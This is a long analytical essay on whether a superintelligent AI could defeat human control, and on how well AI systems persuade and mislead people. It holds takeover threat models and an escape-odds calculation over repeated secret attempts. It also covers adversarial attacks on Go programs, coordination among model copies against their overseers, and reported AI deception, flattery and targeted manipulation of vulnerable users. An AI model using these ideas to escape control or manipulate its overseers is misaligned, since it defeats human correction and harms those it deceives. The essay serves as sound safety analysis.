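In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligence might have: skill at strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economically productive work and improving AI. On this view, a machine that starts with no body, property or legal rights would not stay weak, because each skill could help it get something it lacks. A system that earns money can pay people to do physical jobs, and one that manipulates people well may get them to do those jobs without pay. A system that is good at improving AI might acquire whichever of the other skills it's missing.

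Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on particular skills. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that you can predict losing to a stronger player without predicting the moves. A beginner playing the chess program Stockfish can be almost certain that he'll lose, even though he can't say how. Anyone who could foresee Stockfish's moves would play as well as it does. Similarly, they think they can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say exactly how.

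That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but we are confident about Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games, under fixed rules and from equal positions. There is no such record of contests between AI systems and governments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book's case can't be tested. Yudkowsky answers this kind of complaint by saying that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. That is true of a dropped glass, because we understand gravity well enough to know the glass will reach the floor, but nobody understands conflict between people and machines nearly so well.

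The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He doesn't assume a sudden jump in ability or a single dominant system. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its own situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power (65 per cent).
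2. People have strong incentives to build it (80 per cent).
3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 per cent).
5. Their efforts add up to the permanent disempowerment of all humanity (40 per cent).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

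Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The fifth premise concerns who would win. Changing it to 10 per cent and leaving the others alone lowers the total to about 1 per cent, while changing it to 90 per cent raises the total to about 12 per cent.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy among the tasks in the first premise, which is close to Bostrom's list. But at the fifth premise, Carlsmith gives people better than even odds against systems that beat the best humans at such tasks and have already done great damage.

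### Elephants, mice and Mozart

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the link between ability and power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have vastly bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and he suggested that a superintelligence might stand in the same relation to us.

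Davis also doubted that a machine could easily outwit the united efforts of eight billion people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that he was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made, such as the claim that intelligence could make a machine omnipotent. MIRI is right about that. A machine wouldn't need to be omnipotent to win, and eight billion people have never united about anything.

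The elephant example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a bigger brain automatically brings power. It's a weaker reply to Carlsmith, because his first premise specifies ability at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, and elephants lack that ability.

Davis's practical advice was to give every machine an off switch that it can't reach, and to run power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well. The switch would work for a robot in a laboratory, but it's harder to switch off a model that runs as thousands of copies in several data centres, especially if hospitals and banks depend on it. Somebody also has to notice a reason to use the switch. Keeping such systems away from power grids and weapons seems the more lasting advice, because it limits what a machine controls at the start.

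In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power is what matters. Technology has greatly increased people's power, though their brains have stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

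They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because the outcome depends so much on chance. The forecasting prediction has barely held so far, as AI teams had caught up with professional forecasters by the summer of 2026. The persuasion prediction needs to be tested separately.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that luck sets a limit in some fields but sees no reason for the best humans to be at that limit, since people keep breaking records. It also considers doubts about measuring intelligence unhelpful when the gap is large, since Mozart was definitely cleverer than a tree shrew even if nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

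This deals with the difficulty of measuring intelligence but does less to address the question of power. Mozart was a far better composer than his employer, the Archbishop of Salzburg, but the archbishop's steward ended his employment with a kick. Among people, the cleverer person often isn't the one with authority. The AI Futures Project could fairly answer that the gap in ability between Mozart and the archbishop was tiny compared with the one it has in mind.

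Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on auditing, monitoring and ordinary security practice, such as giving each program only the access it needs. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but compares using them on more capable AI to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. However, Mossad also has a budget, trained officers and a state behind it, and a machine that was equally cunning but had none of these would be a different kind of opponent.

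### Long plans in a noisy world

The most detailed case for human advantage is *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software and hacking. But they distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as running a country for a generation. A short-term product can be judged on its own merits, while a long-term strategy has to run for years before anyone knows whether it was good.

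Barak and Edelman argue that a machine bent on taking over would need long-term goals, and that its opponents would be people with very capable AI that has only short-term goals. Those people could use this AI to write their software, secure their networks and check their plans. People would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were much more useful than AI without them. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

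Barak and Edelman's main reason is that business and politics are noisy, because they involve huge numbers of people who are hard to predict. As with the weather, even the best forecaster gains little beyond some point. Barak and Edelman therefore think that elaborate schemes with many branches would help little.

How much greater ability helps a planner depends on why plans fail. If a plan has 20 steps that all have to work, and each works 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 36 per cent of the time. A better planner who raises each step to 99 per cent will succeed about 82 per cent of the time. But if the 5 per cent failure rate is due entirely to luck, better planning cannot reduce it. In most real plans, some of the risk comes from poor planning and some from luck, and a planner can also change course when a step fails.

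Barak and Edelman support their view with army test scores for Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies about 0.85 and mayors about 0.6. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If raw intelligence were the key to long-term leadership, one would expect leaders to score higher.

But these figures only show which men got the jobs, and medical schools select by examination, while voters and company boards look for other things. Among the executives, those who ran the largest companies scored about twice as far above average as those who ran the smallest. None of these men was anywhere near superhuman, so the data can't show how much a superhuman score would help.

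A reader's comment under the essay raises a harder problem for Barak and Edelman. Their argument requires long, clever plans to fail in general, but a machine needs only one to succeed. Another commenter points out that scientists have long-term goals too. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman made it work.

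The essay's prediction that people with AI help could greatly extend formally verified software has aged well. Such software comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified, and AI systems now write very long computer-checked proofs, so extending it looks much more practical than it did in 2022. The same systems are good at finding security flaws, which helps whichever side finds the flaws first.

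### Chess without a queen

In chess, a strong player can give odds, which means starting with fewer pieces, so we can measure how much skill is worth in resources. On the usual scale, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Between two masters, an extra knight normally decides the game.

Volunteers have adapted the program Leela Chess Zero to play at odds, which means starting with fewer pieces than its opponent. They trained these versions against a program that imitates human play, so the versions look for moves that people will answer badly. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that the best move matters less here than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up more material. He reports that over one month, Leela started without a knight against players with an average rating of 2389 and scored 505 out of 551 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes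 for the whole game. It scored 57 out of 61 in slower games.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, did only slightly better with an extra knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by Larry Kaufman, gives Nakamura's results at three odds. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, also offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 games when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

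| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (usually about a minute each) | Drew |

The versions, hardware and speeds differed, so the table shows only roughly how much material skill can replace. Still, skill made up for far more material than most players would have guessed, though a large enough handicap could outweigh it. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner describes beating Leela within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela could make few threats, and the player could check each one.

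More time also helped people. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance fell by over 100 rating points after Kaufman gave players an extra second per move, although they had also gained experience by then. Xiong said that practice against the queen-odds version had helped. The published scores probably overstate Leela's strength too, because players who start winning move on to harder odds, and players tend to copy its fast pace.

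These results count against the idea that whoever has more resources must win, but they also support Barak and Edelman. A person who was a queen up and could consult even a modest chess program would almost certainly beat Leela, because that program wouldn't make the human mistakes that let Leela win from behind. Real overseers can also do things that chess forbids, such as adding pieces or stopping the game. But a real machine might also gain resources if people kept giving it more.

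### A hole in a superhuman player

In Go, by contrast, a weaker player has beaten a stronger one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, but it lost to amateurs. A human used its trick to beat top Go programs in 2023.

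The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. He even won after giving KataGo, the more skilled player, nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose.

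KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, which stopped the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers, one of which beat an updated version in 91 per cent of games (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search depth. When the defender searched eight times as many positions, this attacker won only 4 per cent, though a different one kept winning fairly often at much greater depths. Using a different type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

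So great skill on average doesn't rule out a disastrous blind spot, and a weaker opponent can find it. Like the researchers, overseers can keep a fixed copy of a model and attack it as often as they like before anything is at stake. But the researchers knew exactly what counted as winning, which is much less clear when the aim is to find out how a model might act against its users. People and the programs they use as guards have blind spots too, and a machine could look for them in the same way.

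### Conquistadors and chimpanzees

Small groups have sometimes defeated large states. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo argued that a modest lead in technology and experience can be enough for a takeover, especially if the newcomers play local powers off against each other.

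Historians give the Spaniards less credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses disease and divisions among the local peoples, along with steel weapons. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population, including its new ruler, before the final siege. Tens of thousands of local allies fought in that siege beside fewer than about a thousand Spaniards. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a civil war.

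Kokotajlo's third example partly answers the point about disease. European diseases gave Afonso de Albuquerque no such help when he seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, though he did not conquer empires. The allies make the analogy more worrying in one way, since the peoples who helped Cortés had their own reasons and still ended up under Spanish rule. A machine might likewise find human partners who expected to benefit.

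But these cases are famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The Spaniards also weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. The conquests show that a small force can beat a divided society, but they provide very little evidence about what intelligence adds.

Chimpanzees look like a better comparison, because the difference in intellect is real. They are stronger than we are, and their survival now depends on what people decide. Yet humans had roughly modern brains for some 200,000 years before they had anything like this power over other animals.

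In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the delay. He argues that humans dominate because they learn from one another and accumulate knowledge over generations, so that a society works as a "collective brain". For example, the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, where the local people lived well. The explorers were intelligent but didn't know how to prepare the local food. Barak and Edelman agree that passing on knowledge may matter more than the gap between individual minds. The economist E. Glen Weyl goes further, saying that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

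If Henrich is right, a lone machine is less frightening than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. But models start with much of what people have written down, and they needn't work alone, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem showed. They might form a collective brain of their own in much less than 200,000 years. That brain would have a weakness that human societies mostly lack, because a trick that fools one copy, like the ring of stones in Go, will probably fool them all.

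Chimpanzees also didn't build humans, test them or own the forests' electricity supply. People have chances to prevent a contest that chimpanzees never had.

### Reserves, second chances and allies

The gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability, shows how skill, resources and luck combine. Two players bet one chip at a time until one of them has all 100. The challenger is slightly more likely to win each bet, and starts with either 1 chip or 10.

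| Challenger's chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning everything from 1 chip | Chance from 10 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 51 per cent | 4 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 18 per cent | 87 per cent |

A noisier world moves the challenger up the table, because luck decides more of the bets. Starting with more chips helps a great deal at any level of skill. Real conflicts aren't a series of equal bets, and people can refuse to play, but the table shows why Davis's advice about power grids and weapons matters so much.

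People may give AI much of their power voluntarily. The AI Futures Project expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Asking a chatbot for advice is far from putting it in command, but an official who always takes the advice has given away some power.

The outcome also depends on whether the challenger gets a second chance. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, but he survived because his allies took him in. Suppose a machine has a 1 per cent chance of success each time it secretly tries to escape control. If its overseers catch every failure and shut it down, its total chance stays at 1 per cent. If they catch only one failure in ten, it can usually try again, and its total chance rises to about 9 per cent. If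 they catch one in a hundred, it rises to about 50 per cent. Overseers can therefore greatly improve their odds by catching more failed attempts, even if they can't make each attempt harder.

People can learn between attempts as well. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a player who had struggled against the chess engine Leela, even when it started without a knight, won with a 250-year-old opening. Anyone can now copy the idea. But learning doesn't help if an attempt succeeds so completely that people never get another chance.

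The strongest argument on the human side is that people will have AI helping them, but this argument fails if those AIs turn against them. A comment on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* suggests that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI might pursue a shared aim without the bargaining that human groups need. They wouldn't have to conspire if their training had given them all the same aim. But a copy whose aim is to do its own job well, even when that job is catching other copies, has no reason to join them.

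Nobody knows which of these is more likely in systems much more capable than today's. Developers can improve their chances by having differently trained models check each other, but most models learn from much the same text, so the loyalties of models from different companies may be less independent than they seem.

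## How well can AI systems persuade and mislead people?

People who can cut a machine's power could still lose control of it if it persuaded them not to. Bostrom includes social manipulation in his list of superpowers, and researchers have tested how well AI can change people's minds in experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of AI persuasion as "a way of exerting influence to shape a belief or action". Rational persuasion does this with reasons and sound arguments. Manipulation misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases, and deception is manipulation that aims to make someone believe something false. Suppose a model argues that it should have more computing power. Showing its overseers accurate test results would be rational persuasion, playing on their fear of a rival company would be manipulation,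 and inventing test results would be deception. A model can also deceive people by making true statements while leaving out important facts, which psychologists call paltering.

Overseers differ from the people tested in most experiments, who are members of the public with no special training and can't ask anyone else during the conversation. An overseer at an AI company usually knows that the system might mislead people and can ask a colleague for a second opinion. But overseers may also work with the same system every day for months, which gives it far more chances to influence them.

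### Changing minds in conversation

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion tried to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

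The published data contained mistakes. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that a coding error had added stray rows and that the team had applied its rules for excluding participants inconsistently. The finding looks sound, however. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

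In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants moved towards its position were about 82 per cent higher than for participants who debated a person. For example, if 30 in 100 people would move towards a human opponent, about 44 in 100 would move towards GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over people could have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

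Personal data mattered far less in a much larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average shift towards the model's position was 9.4 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

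Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted participants' opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to use plenty of facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to participants' moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive.

Larger models persuaded people better, but later training mattered more. On average, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o. Controlling access to the largest models therefore won't prevent people from obtaining persuasive AI.

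The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions than for the other. When the more persuasive version was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that makes 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. People have little chance of checking so many claims during a conversation.

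### Right answers and wrong ones

It is hard to tell whether a change of political opinion leaves someone better or worse informed, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong like quiz answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, avoided this problem with a quiz. They paid 888 quiz takers for correct answers and paid 354 other people for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader for some quiz takers, and others had no persuader.

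| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Paid person | 78 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82 per cent | 55 per cent |

Claude was better than people at both helping quiz takers and misleading them. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers got about 15 fewer answers right in every 100, roughly twice the drop caused by human persuaders. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over people, but it also misled quiz takers more often than people had.

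Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth question. One reason seems to be that people caught Claude arguing for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer that Claude was arguing against, the share of later answers that matched what Claude argued for fell from 73 to 61 per cent. Catching a human persuader in the same way made almost no difference.

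This should encourage overseers, who also see a system's work repeatedly. But the quiz takers could tell that Claude was misleading them only when they already knew the answer, and overseers need AI most for questions they can't answer themselves.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI could also make people believe conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and told a model to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. People who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative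 than did those who heard the case against one.

Newer models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. Some of the effect remained because the model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out context. An overseer who checked each statement separately could find nothing wrong and still reach a false conclusion.

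However, when a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Such a correction can therefore undo a good deal of deception, if someone realises it is needed.

### Has superhuman persuasion arrived?

In October 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The early evidence was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context. Many of the studies compared AI with people who had no particular skill at persuasion.

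Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against much stronger human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the political issues everyone would argue about. The debaters did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also included winners of an online persuasion tournament and canvassers from a fundraising company, half of whom had held roughly 10,000 or more canvassing conversations in their careers. Members of the public talked by text to a person or an AI system without being told which.

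| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, out of 100 | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by only about a point, which could have been chance. No individual debater, tournament winner or ordinary person did better than the AI systems' average.

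In this setting, Altman was right, but the AI systems' advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human speed and length, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like superiority in speed, with no sign yet of superiority in quality. It also suggests that overseers could easily protect themselves by insisting on short messages and taking their time over them.

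Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A final experiment tested behaviour as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence a person, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

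Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests looks weaker now, because Claude beat professional fundraisers at getting people to donate money and beat paid persuaders at getting quiz takers to choose answers that cost them money. But the amounts were tiny, and giving to charity isn't really against someone's interests if they're glad they did it. Nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings.

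### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to spend about ten minutes discussing a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips its arguments into everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for things like planning trips. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

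The secret campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would move 1 per cent of voters and the open conversation would move 21 per cent.

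One problem was that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade. But even after allowing for these users, the estimated effect was less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, so passing remarks are probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

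Staff at an AI company talk to models about AI research all day, so a model with an aim of its own would have many more opportunities to persuade people than this chatbot had. But more opportunities might not help it much. The users whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities heard more than twice as many of its arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. However, the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a system that had learned from experience when to bring something up might do better.

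Most effects also fade. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that a five-minute chat had only a faint effect on how warmly people felt towards the other party a week later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger effect at two weeks than immediately after the interaction, but it had only about fifty participants.

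Because the effects of persuasion fade, persuasive AI is less dangerous in an election months away than in a decision that people make on the spot and can't reverse. If a model persuades an overseer to give it network access, it may not matter that the overseer has second thoughts the following week.

### Misleading answers without a plan

In all these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade. A model can also learn to mislead people without being asked to or planning to. If human raters can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training a model on their ratings reinforces both.

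In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training models of the time on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made evaluators who had only a few minutes to check each answer more likely to approve of the model's work, but it did not make the work more likely to be correct. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming tasks.

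Rewarding only correct answers avoided much of the problem and made the answers more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this training didn't reward the model for explaining itself well, so its explanations often left evaluators unsure. A developer who compared the two methods by people's approval could easily choose the wrong one.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, arises in a similar way. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery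 in check. Myra Cheng and colleagues later found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering models more.

An overseer has reason to worry about being misled even by a system with no hidden aim. A model asked whether a safety test was adequate may say yes because people tend to like that answer.

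Training can also produce manipulation that most evaluators would never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. The users weren't real people, but the result shows how a model could behave well with a sceptical auditor and still manipulate more vulnerable users.

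Rewarding models for persuasion can make them fabricate more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training that rewarded models only for changing another party's beliefs. The number of fabrications per game more than quadrupled. Penalising misleading tactics and providing guidance on honest ones gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and good behaviour. However, penalties can work only on tactics that the developer can detect.

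### Deception in games

Deception has a more obvious use in games. In the 2017 paper *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over a set of objects. Without being taught to, some programs learned to feign interest in an object that was worthless to them so they could later concede it.

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, make private deals and then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. Meta had tried to make it largely honest, but Peter Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2024), found games in which it had betrayed its allies. Playing as France, for example, it arranged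 with Germany to trick England, then assured England of its support.

Cicero probably won through strategy rather than lying. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) examined about two dozen further games and found that Cicero's strategy let it consistently outplay people, though it was still worse than them at deception and persuasion. Cicero is therefore good evidence that a system can deceive people despite its developer's efforts to prevent it, but weak evidence that it can do so unusually well. Later models write far more fluently, so Cicero's weakness as a negotiator is little guide to how well they negotiate.

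### Manipulation in safety frameworks

Developers disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, made it one of four categories of dangerous ability to track. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

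The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. In China, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI include persuasion in their risk framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were generally more persuasive in their experiments. Weaker attempts often strengthened the participant's original opinion.

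The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that in experiments AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs. It found that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The studies of elite debaters and everyday chatbot use, which came out after the report's publication in February, make its conclusion about persuasiveness look cautious and its finding of limited real-world use easier to understand.

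These policies mainly address people who use AI to manipulate the public. A model that wins over a few of its developer's staff is a different problem, because it could do great damage without changing public opinion.

### Would it work on overseers?

Yudkowsky tried to test this long before capable chatbots existed. Starting in 2002, he played an AI locked in a box and argued by text for at least two hours with people who had said they would never let it out. By his own account, he won three of five games. He has never published the transcripts, so nobody can tell what persuaded the losers or whether they would have given in if something real had been at stake. Still, the games suggest that people can sometimes be persuaded even when they have been warned and firmly intend to refuse.

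Sceptics about superhuman persuasion reply that people discount persuaders they distrust. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we usually think and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. The quiz takers who caught Claude out fit this view. So do the conspiracy experiments, where people were easier to persuade the more they trusted AI and harder to persuade if they used it often. In recent research cited by Velez and colleagues, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that language models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

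Distrusting AI only partly protects people from being persuaded by it. Costello said in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) that the debunking conversations worked even on people who strongly distrusted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. Being suspicious of a particular claim or motive probably helps more than just knowing that the speaker is a machine.

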